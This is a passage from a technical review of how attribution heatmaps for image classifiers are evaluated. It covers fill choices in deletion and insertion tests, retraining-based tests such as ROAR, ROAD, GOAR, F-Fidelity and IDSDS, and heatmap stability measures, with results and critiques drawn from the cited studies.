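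A fill can also add evidence. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of green fill, which may raise the score for "grass". Sometimes the score stays high without good reason. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, the network's output for the class was still 0.38 after black fill covered most of the picture. Even the outline of the removed area can reveal what the object is, so *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses the information in the mask separately from the information in the pixels.

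People can't reliably judge a fill's effect on a network by how strange it looks to them. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently. The standard version quickly lost confidence when they filled patches with the average colour of the data set. The other version, whose training included heavily altered images, still gave the right answer with confidence when much of the photo was missing.

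### Eleven fills on one network

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of fill affects comparisons between attribution methods. They applied more than 15 methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photos, using a ResNet-50, and computed deletion scores with 11 fills. The fills were solid colours (such as black or the photo's average colour), random noise, pixels shuffled within the photo, and versions of the photo with scrambled spatial frequencies.

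The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that made a favourite method look good. Picard and colleagues found the same instability on a vision transformer, using nine fills and 6,000 heatmaps.

The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet-50, but the researchers argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how far out-of-distribution each altered photo was by its distance from the most similar training image in the network's representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to real photos. Insertion starts from pure fill, so a map scores well if it makes the image recognisable to the network in as few steps as possible. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images more than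 what it used in the original photo.

The disagreement also occurs in linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so strange images are not its only cause. Picard and colleagues prove that with black fill, the best deletion order sorts the pixels by weight times value, wᵢxᵢ, because this is how much the score falls when pixel i becomes zero. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value all give this order. They also consider adding random noise to a pixel instead of replacing it. The change in the score then depends only on the weight wᵢ, and they conclude that the best methods are plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

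The second result has a sign error. Picard and colleagues use noise between 0 and 1, which brightens each pixel by 0.5 on average and so raises the score if the weight is positive. In the two-patch example, noise on the first patch raises the average score from 2.2 to 3.2, while noise on the second raises it only to 2.7. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from starting with the smallest weight, the reverse of the gradient map's order. Gradient maps would be best if the noise darkened the pixels on average. The broader point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone in the noise test and on weights times values in the other.

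Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a region while keeping the image in-distribution. They measured information removal by how far the network's logits fell. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also pushed the image further out-of-distribution. Most fills were also not neutral, since the network often confidently assigned a class to an image consisting entirely of fill.

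They therefore used feature visualisation to design a separate fill for each network. This technique adjusts an image until the network's internal activity reaches a chosen target. The target here was zero activity in the layer just before the output, so that the logits contain only the constants the network always adds. To keep the fill similar to natural images, they fixed the strength of each spatial frequency at the data set's average and adjusted only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear.

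This fill gave a better trade-off than the others, which is not very surprising, since it was designed to leave the network with no information. But a patch of it inside a real photo may affect the network differently from an image made entirely of it, and a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

Some rankings depend less on the fill. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, one of them in two versions, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, filling removed pixels with black, the average ImageNet colour or a blurred copy of the photo. On the transformer ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.254 with black to 0.323 with blur. But the order of the ten entries was the same for the average colour and blur, and black only swapped the sixth and seventh. These three fills are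 less varied than the eleven that Picard and colleagues used, which probably explains part of the difference in results. The results suggest that a ranking can stay the same across the most common fills, though it might change with noise or shuffled pixels.

### Fills that look more natural

Blur keeps the general colours of a region and removes the detail. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced missingness bias in ResNets without eliminating it. They could also still roughly tell what photos showed after blurring them entirely. If a network recognises a school bus mainly as a large yellow shape, blurring the bus removes very little of what the network uses.

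Inpainting replaces removed pixels with content that matches their surroundings. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, used a simple inpainting algorithm for pixel flipping to avoid visible artefacts. Diffusion models, which produce realistic images, can also generate new content to replace the pixels.

Blücher and colleagues compared five fills by removing patches in random order and measuring how much of the original class's probability remained. Diffusion inpainting preserved the most. Patches from a random training photo preserved much less because they gave the network contradictory evidence, even though each patch was natural.

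Picard and colleagues object that inpainting can put back what the tester wanted to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, and a heatmap correctly highlights the snow. The tester removes some of it, and the inpainting model uses the remaining pixels to fill the gap with more snow. The network's husky score stays high, so the test counts a correct map as wrong. In another example, they removed a random set of pixels and a more structured set from the same photo. The diffusion model restored almost the same picture both times, so the two maps would have similar deletion scores.

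Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to measure. Inpainting measures what a region adds to the rest of the photo. If the rest is enough to reconstruct the snow, the removed part adds little, but this doesn't show whether the network relied on snow. The result also depends on what the inpainting model tends to generate, and the tester has to separate that effect from the classifier's behavior.

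Some fields have better fills. For detectors of AI-edited images, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that the tester can replace a region with the same region of the source photo. In medical images, the absence of something can be a sign of disease, so a uniform colour may not be neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) therefore also tried the average of all healthy training images as a fill. The results of the removal tests still varied with the fill.

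### Leaving patches out

With vision transformers, the tester can remove a patch without any fill. A transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers can work with any number of tokens, so the tester can drop the tokens for the removed patches. This is impossible in a convolutional network, which slides its filters across a complete grid of pixels.

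When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from the input to the transformer ViT-S, its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more examples in which a transformer still classifies a photo correctly without some of its tokens, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked photo.

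The removal test also began to distinguish good maps from bad ones. Removing the patches ranked highest by ViT-S's own LIME map changed the model's answers fastest. The map from a separately trained ViT-S came second, and following the ResNet or random maps had little effect. The transformer itself accounts for some of the improvement, since black squares disturbed ViT-S less than ResNet-50, but dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

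An incomplete set of tokens could also be out of distribution for a transformer trained only on complete images. Jain and colleagues checked this by training another ViT-S with half of the patches missing, and it responded to removals much as the original did. Dropping tokens still removes whole patches, so it can't test the finer detail in a heatmap.

Attention masking has the same purpose, but the tester blocks the removed patches inside the attention layers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared it with three fills on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Two fills, black and white, were far outside the scans' intensity range, and the third was the lowest intensity in each scan. The table shows some of the deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout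 is a class-specific version of rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM is barely better than a random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the difference between them is 0.176. All the scores for black fill are close to one third, the average that a three-class network would get if it ignored the scan. The black patches apparently ruined the prediction almost immediately, wherever they were, so a good map could not score much better than a random order. A score of 0.347 might have looked good without the random order for comparison.

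In these results, the ranking of methods depends on the fill, but less strongly than Poolpol and colleagues conclude. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout trade first place but never differ by more than 0.010, and HiResCAM does worst of the attribution methods in every column. The gap between the good maps and a random order changes most. With the lowest-intensity fill, that gap is 0.153 for Grad-CAM, nearly as large as with attention masking. The problem with black may therefore have been its extreme value more than the use of a fill.

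The study is also small, covering one task, one architecture and 116 test scans. The network classified only 57% of the scans correctly. A map can be faithful to a poor model, as Poolpol and colleagues point out, but if a network is unsure to begin with, its score has less room to fall, which makes it harder to tell maps apart.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that some comparisons are unfair for a reason unrelated to the fill. The deletion test tracks the score of one class, so it favors class-specific methods such as Grad-CAM over rollout and other plain attention maps, which ignore the class being explained. To remove this advantage, they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over all classes. With attention masking, the deletion scores of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and 0.409, respectively. Plain attention rollout scored 0.413, which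 was better than Grad-CAM and about as good as Gradient Attention Rollout.

Much of the lead of the gradient-based methods therefore seems to come from computing the map for a specific class. The averaged maps also use absolute gradients, whereas the originals discard negative values, and this may account for part of the drop in performance. A class-specific map is still the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know why the network classified a scan as malignant, so its advantage matters in practice.

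### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher and colleagues tried to cancel out the effect of the fill. Their starting point is R, the area under the curve when the tester removes patches in random order. A harsh fill makes the score collapse quickly, so R is low, while a gentle fill gives a high R. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a perfect map can beat the random order by at most R on deletion and by at most 1 − R on insertion. When R is 0.2, for instance, deletion leaves good maps little room to stand out, while insertion leaves them plenty. They therefore add the two improvements over the random order, using the same fill for both:

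SRG = (insertion − R) + (R − deletion) = insertion − deletion

The result is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). R cancels out, and a random order scores 0 on average. In the four-patch example from the previous section, the best order has an SRG of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

SRG was tested on 100 ImageNet photos with 40 set-ups, which combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods on deletion and 23 on insertion, but only 7 on SRG. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of methods that were next to each other or near the bottom. Deletion and insertion, the older scores, could give opposite results. When the fill came from random training photos, deletion ranked Integrated Gradients above LRP and plain gradient maps, while insertion ranked it below both. With diffusion inpainting, deletion ranked it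 below both and insertion ranked it above them.

Blücher and colleagues also checked how much a method gains when the test uses the same fill as the method. They computed Shapley values, which require hiding patches, with several fills, and tested each version with a simple inpainting algorithm as the fill. The SRG was 0.47 when the Shapley values used the same algorithm and 0.40 when they used the average colour. LRP, the best of the methods that do not hide patches, reached 0.35. The matching fill clearly helped, but Shapley values scored higher than LRP with either fill.

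Other researchers have adopted SRG. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), for example, uses it with the average colour as the fill because SRG is more reliable than either score alone. But Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 methods and 10 fills, using 14,000 heatmaps, and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They write in the main text that SRG does not entirely solve the problem, but in the appendix they call it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because none of their fills removed much information. This explanation is uncertain, because one of those fills, patches from random training photos, did make the score fall steeply. The two studies also compared different attribution methods.

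SRG still depends partly on the fill, even in a simple linear model. In the two-patch example, a map that ranks the first patch higher has an SRG of 0.10 with black fill and −0.15 with grey. The opposite ranking has an SRG of −0.10 with black and 0.15 with grey. Subtraction corrects for how harsh a fill is, but comparing a patch with black still tests something different from comparing it with grey.

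## Does retraining the model make the removal test fair?

A network trained only on intact photos may react to the holes in a damaged one, regardless of what was removed. One remedy is to train a network on damaged photos, so that holes are no longer unusual input. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test based on this idea called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

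### How ROAR works

The tester trains a network, makes a heatmap for every training and test image, and replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image, say the top 30%, with an average colour. The tester then trains a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. If the attribution method is good, this accuracy should be much lower, because the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels lack. As a control, the tester repeats the procedure with randomly chosen pixels.

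Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They removed the useless features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but it stayed level with retraining until all 12 useless features were gone.

They then compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photos of birds) and Food-101 (photos of dishes). They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each combination. On intact ImageNet photos, the original network was 76.7% accurate. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike its training data, not from missing information.

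The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained on ImageNet after 90% of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy is better. Guided Backprop is a gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. Its variant SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and another variant, VarGrad, takes their variance.

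| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edges in the image | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than choosing pixels at random, and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Hooker and colleagues write that this held on every data set and at every level of removal. In their full results, however, Guided Backprop did slightly better than random on all three data sets when they removed only 10% of the pixels.

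The poor results are partly due to how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. A gradient map gives a pixel a negative value if brightening it would lower the score. They sorted by signed value, so strongly negative pixels counted as the least important, even though the network may depend on them heavily. When they squared the values first, all three methods did only slightly better than random, so squaring doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than everything else.

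### A different network and redundant pixels

ROAR tests the original network's heatmaps by measuring the accuracy of a retrained network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduced an attribution method based on generated comparison images, objects that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a data set's key features more than how well it explains a particular model.

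The objection matters most when accuracy does not drop. For the network that recognises cows by the meadow, a faithful heatmap highlights the grass, so the tester removes the grass from every photo and retrains. The new network learns to recognise cows by their heads, so its accuracy stays high and the heatmap gets a bad score despite being faithful.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, describe the same problem for text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", an explanation may correctly mark "great" as the decisive word. If the tester masks it, a retrained classifier can still use "liked". Their solution, Recursive ROAR, removes a few words, retrains, makes new explanations from the retrained classifier, and repeats. The new explanations should mark "liked", which is then removed in the next round. On the artificial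 data with 16 features, this recovered the ideal order of removal, whereas ordinary ROAR did not. But each round explains a new model, which takes the test even further from the model the user wanted to understand.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight attribution methods at five removal levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. The paper therefore used the small photos of CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet.

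### When the holes reveal the class

A retrained network can also learn to read the shape of the holes. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed this leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about the class C:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the class before X is known, and H(C | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. With two equally common classes, H(C) is 1 bit. The more information a damaged image holds about the class, the more accurate a retrained network can be. If the image holds 0.5 bits in this two-class case, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75% and 89%.

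Let x′ be the damaged image and M the mask, which is the pattern of removed pixels. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The test should measure I(C; x′ | M), the information the damaged image gives about the class when the mask is already known. I(C; M) is the information the mask gives on its own, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask adds when the damaged image is already known. If the holes are obvious, the damaged image already shows the mask, so I(C; M | x′) is zero and nothing cancels the leak, I(C; M).

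For example, suppose a network must tell whether an object is in the left or right half of a plain image. A perfect heatmap marks the half with the object, and the tester fills that half with black. The other half is empty, so its pixels contribute 0 bits, but the position of the black half reveals the class, which contributes 1 bit. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so a retrained network is always right, and a perfect heatmap looks useless under ROAR. If the fill matched the background exactly, nobody could tell which half was missing. The total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and accuracy would fall to 50%, as it should for a perfect heatmap.

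The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 heatmaps, without the photos' colours. With masks from one heatmap method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photos.

### ROAD: hiding the holes

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels so that the holes are hard to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, where the four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a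 network can't recognise the fill by its smoothness.

The ROAD paper ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 twice, removing the most important pixels first in one ranking and the least important first in the other. When a constant colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings were unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. ROAD's fill raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. With this fill, retraining also had little effect on the rankings. Those with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining and takes 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

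The results on Food-101, whose photos are much larger, are mixed. Retraining still made little difference, with a correlation of 0.81 for both orders of removal. Without retraining, however, agreement between the two orders fell from 0.32 with a constant colour to −0.03 with the new fill. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. But ROAD's main advantage on CIFAR-10, consistency between the two orders, disappeared on the larger photos. Agreement is also limited evidence of accuracy, since the two orders can detect different errors.

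### Do ROAR and ROAD reward smooth maps?

The most recent dispute is about whether these tests favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) gave an early sign that they might. It suggested that Grad-CAM beat the paper's method on ROAR because Grad-CAM's maps were smoother. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method largely closed the gap.

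Song, Cha and Seo studied the effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, new version 2026). They either blurred heatmaps or replaced each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about the network. They compared the altered and unaltered maps across nine kinds of map, three data sets and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Taking the highest nearby value improved them in 74 and 76, respectively. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

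This alone doesn't prove that the tests are wrong, because a change can improve a heatmap without adding information about the network. For example, reversing a map that ranks every pixel backwards clearly makes it better. Blurring may similarly improve a noisy map by averaging out the noise.

A simpler experiment by Song and colleagues is more convincing. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photos, they removed half of each image, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the network, but accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and only 28% with the rectangle. A retrained network can apparently reconstruct much of the image from the pixels between small holes, but not from those around a large one. Wang and Wang found the opposite without retraining, where scattered holes did more damage than connected ones.

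Hooker and colleagues' control removed scattered pixels. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels. The lead of these two methods may therefore come partly from the shape of the regions they remove. Removing a random rectangle of the same size would have been a useful second control.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the maps are alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, but don't advise against using either test. Across methods, a simple measure of the masks' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Smoothness may not have caused all of that variation, because better maps might also tend to be smoother.

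### GOAR: shifting the image instead of removing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ only in two pixels, by 1 in the first and by 2 in the second. A map with the values (1, 2) matches this difference, unlike a map with (2, 1). But a retrained network can separate the classes as long as either pixel remains. It fails only after both are removed, whichever map is used, so the test scores the two maps equally.

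GOAR instead subtracts a multiple of the heatmap from the image, which changes many pixels a little. The subtraction can leave a faint pattern that reveals the class, so a diffusion model adds some noise and then removes it, which brings the image closer to natural ones. The tester then retrains the network on the resulting images and counts how many images it has misclassified for at least one of the subtraction strengths tried so far.

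On artificial data, Park and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct explanation. GOAR scored the noisier versions lower, while ROAR and ROAD gave them all about the same score. On three collections of small images, GOAR separated the attribution methods clearly and ranked plain gradients and SmoothGrad highest, although SmoothGrad had done worse than random in ROAR.

The two tests probably contradict each other because they measure different things. A gradient map gives a direction in which to change the image, so it makes sense to subtract the map from the image. A Grad-CAM map, which was not among those tested, only marks where the evidence is, and its values are not changes in brightness. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels can be appropriate for ranking them. GOAR is also slow, because a diffusion model must process the whole data set.

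### F-Fidelity: training once on random holes

ROAR uses the heatmaps to choose which pixels to remove from the training images. This causes the leak and also means that every attribution method needs a new network. Removing pixels at random avoids both problems. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune (continue training) a copy of the network on images with randomly placed holes, then use this copy to test every method.

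The test removes a random subset of the top-ranked pixels, but never more pixels per image than were removed when fine-tuning the copy. Suppose the image has 1,000 pixels, the limit is 10% of them, and the tester wants to remove half of the top-ranked set. If the set has 100 pixels, the tester removes 50. If it has 400, half would be 200, but the limit allows only 100. The score is the drop in accuracy, averaged over many random draws. A second score uses the lowest-ranked pixels instead and should be small if the map is good.

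Zheng and colleagues checked this by taking a set of heatmaps and replacing increasing proportions with noise, up to 100%, on the assumption that more noise makes a worse explanation. The table shows how well each test recovered the resulting order of quality when it removed top-ranked pixels. The numbers are Spearman correlations, with signs set so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse.

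| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in all four columns. In three of them, random partial removal did just as well without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made a visible difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. All four tests recovered the order perfectly when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead.

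ROAR's order for Grad-CAM was almost perfectly reversed. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possibly unsuccessful retraining. The noisier maps scored better, which also complicates the claim that ROAR rewards smooth maps.

Recovering a known order is a useful minimum requirement, but it only involves comparing a map with damaged versions of itself. A test that gives smoother maps higher scores could meet this requirement, since noise presumably makes maps less smooth, and still be unable to compare Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients.

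### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, also fine-tune on random holes, but they remove the same regions for every heatmap. They divide each image into P = 16 equal patches, remove one patch at a time and record the drop in the logit of the correct class. For each patch, they also add up the heatmap's values. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the Spearman correlation r between these sums and the drops, averaged over N images:

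IDSDS = (1/N) Σₙ r( (Aₙ₁, …, Aₙₚ), (Dₙ₁, …, Dₙₚ) )

Dₙₘ = f(xₙ) − f(xₙ without patch m)

Here Aₙₘ is the sum of the heatmap's values in patch m of image n. Suppose an image has four patches, with drops of 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.2 and heatmap sums of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The heatmap ranks the second and third patches in the opposite order from the drops, so r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

During fine-tuning, half of the training images have one randomly chosen patch missing, and the other half are intact. The test compares an intact image with images that lack one patch, so the network has trained on exactly the kinds of image that it meets in the test. The holes can't leak the class because their position has nothing to do with the image. Knowing the class doesn't change the probability of any mask, so H(M | C) = H(M) and

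I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C) = 0

The fixed patches should also stop a smooth map from gaining an advantage by producing larger holes, but Song and colleagues did not test this score.

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 methods on ImageNet, most of them on a ResNet-50. The table shows some of the scores with and without fine-tuning.

| Method | With fine-tuning (IDSDS) | Without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
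| Integrated Gradients, random-noise reference | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 |

Fine-tuning changed which method ranked first, but the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.89, so the general order held. Even the best score was low. Networks designed to be easier to explain scored much higher, up to 0.797 for BagNet-33. BagNet scores well partly because it classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions, so removing one patch takes away little more than that patch's own contribution.

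In ROAR, SmoothGrad-Squared greatly improved Integrated Gradients, but here it lowers the score from 0.196 to 0.075. One likely reason is that squaring hides whether a patch counts for or against the class. Removing a patch that counts against the class raises the class's logit, and a map with only positive values can't show that. Dropping the signs of the best method's values halved its score to 0.125.

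The score depends little on the fill. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random noise instead of zeros, the new ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for zeros. With blur, the correlation was 0.96. Apparently, a fill no longer acts as unfamiliar input once the network has been trained on it. They tried only three fills, but their rankings were far more stable than the deletion rankings that Picard and colleagues obtained with eleven.

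The number of patches affects the scores more than the ranking. Rankings with 4 and 16 patches correlated at 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches at 0.90. But with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close to tell apart. The test therefore can't check fine detail, such as whether a map marks a bird's eye or the feathers next to it.

Removing single patches also has the same weakness as infidelity with single removals. When either of two parts is enough for the network, both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues reply that every explanation simplifies the network and that no single degree of simplification is correct. This fairly defends the score as a measure of individual effects, but the score can't show whether a map has found parts that matter only together.

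### Is the fine-tuned network still the same model?

Fine-tuning changes a network much less than training a new one from scratch. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of Hesse and colleagues' ResNet-50 on intact images rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probabilities that the original and fine-tuned versions gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 for two unrelated networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. The two versions' Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.193 for the unrelated networks.

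This shows that the versions are similar, but two different architectures are a lenient comparison. A stricter one would be a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for just as long on intact photos. The versions also differ in the behaviour that the test measures. When the researchers removed the most damaging patch from each image, the original was 41.9% accurate and the fine-tuned version 54.0%. The fine-tuned network may have stopped overreacting to holes, or it may have learned to use other evidence when a patch is missing, in which case its response no longer shows what the original relied on.

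F-Fidelity takes heatmaps from the original network and tests them on the fine-tuned copy, so a faithful heatmap can score lower where the two networks disagree. Hesse and colleagues use the fine-tuned network both to make the heatmaps and to test them. This removes the mismatch, but the score then strictly applies only to that network. They suggest using the fine-tuned network in place of the original, since it is about as accurate. Anyone who has to explain a network already in use still needs to assume that the ranking of heatmap methods carries over to it.

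## How is the stability of a heatmap measured?

To test whether a heatmap is stable under small, ordinary changes to an image, the tester makes copies of the image with such changes, computes a heatmap for each copy, and measures how much these heatmaps differ from the original image's heatmap. The result depends on which copies the tester makes and how the tester compares the heatmaps.

### The basic measures

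Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. It divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the image and takes the largest ratio found near the image:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here φ(x) is the heatmap of image x, x′ is an altered copy of x, and ε limits the size of the alteration. The double bars stand for distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. A lower ratio means a more stable heatmap. If an alteration of size 0.5 changes the heatmap by 2, the ratio is 4.

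Nobody can try every copy, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a search that picks the next copy to try based on earlier results. They allowed 200 heatmaps per image for most attribution methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They see no ideal value for the ratio and use it only to compare methods. The comparison requires maps on the same scale, because multiplying every value in a method's maps by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten.

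Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with infidelity, leaves out the division:

SENS_MAX(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Bhatt and colleagues also define average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over randomly drawn copies:

SENS_AVG(x) = E_x′ [ ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ]

If the heatmaps for four perturbed copies of an image differ from the original heatmap by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average sensitivity is 0.3 and the max-sensitivity is 0.9. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends checking the maximum too, because a low average can hide one large change, which matters most in high-stakes uses.

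Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity from 50 copies of each image, randomly changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. They first rescaled every map to a length of 1, so that identical maps are 0 apart, unrelated maps about 1.41 and exactly opposite maps 2. On ImageNet, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values had a max-sensitivity of 1.16, and Integrated Gradients had 0.93. Both distances are closer to that of unrelated maps than to that of identical ones.

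The definition concerns the worst change within the radius, but 50 random copies are unlikely to include anything close to it. In practice, the measure describes stability under random noise, and a deliberate search can find much larger changes.

### A correct map that jumps

Suppose a network's score for a two-pixel image is max(a, b), the brightness of the brighter pixel. At (0.50, 0.49) the gradient map is (1, 0), because a tiny change to the second pixel does not affect the score. At (0.49, 0.50) the map is (0, 1). The score is 0.50 both times, and both maps are correct. But the images are 0.0141 apart and the maps are 1.41 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is 100.

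The ratio has no upper limit. For the points (0.500, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.500), it is 1,000, while the max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input. Their scores have kinks like the one in max(a, b), so the Lipschitz ratio of a gradient map can be unbounded, whereas max-sensitivity is finite as long as the map's values are.

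The jump comes from the score itself, but neither measure can show this. Rahnama calls this difficulty of assigning fault the blame problem, and it also affects pixel removal.

A heatmap should not necessarily stay the same just because the score does. In the max(a, b) example, the score stays the same even though the pixel that determines it changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to handwritten digits and found that the predicted probability barely moved while the heatmaps changed considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion. This may well be a fault in the attribution methods, but the pixels that determine the score may also have changed.

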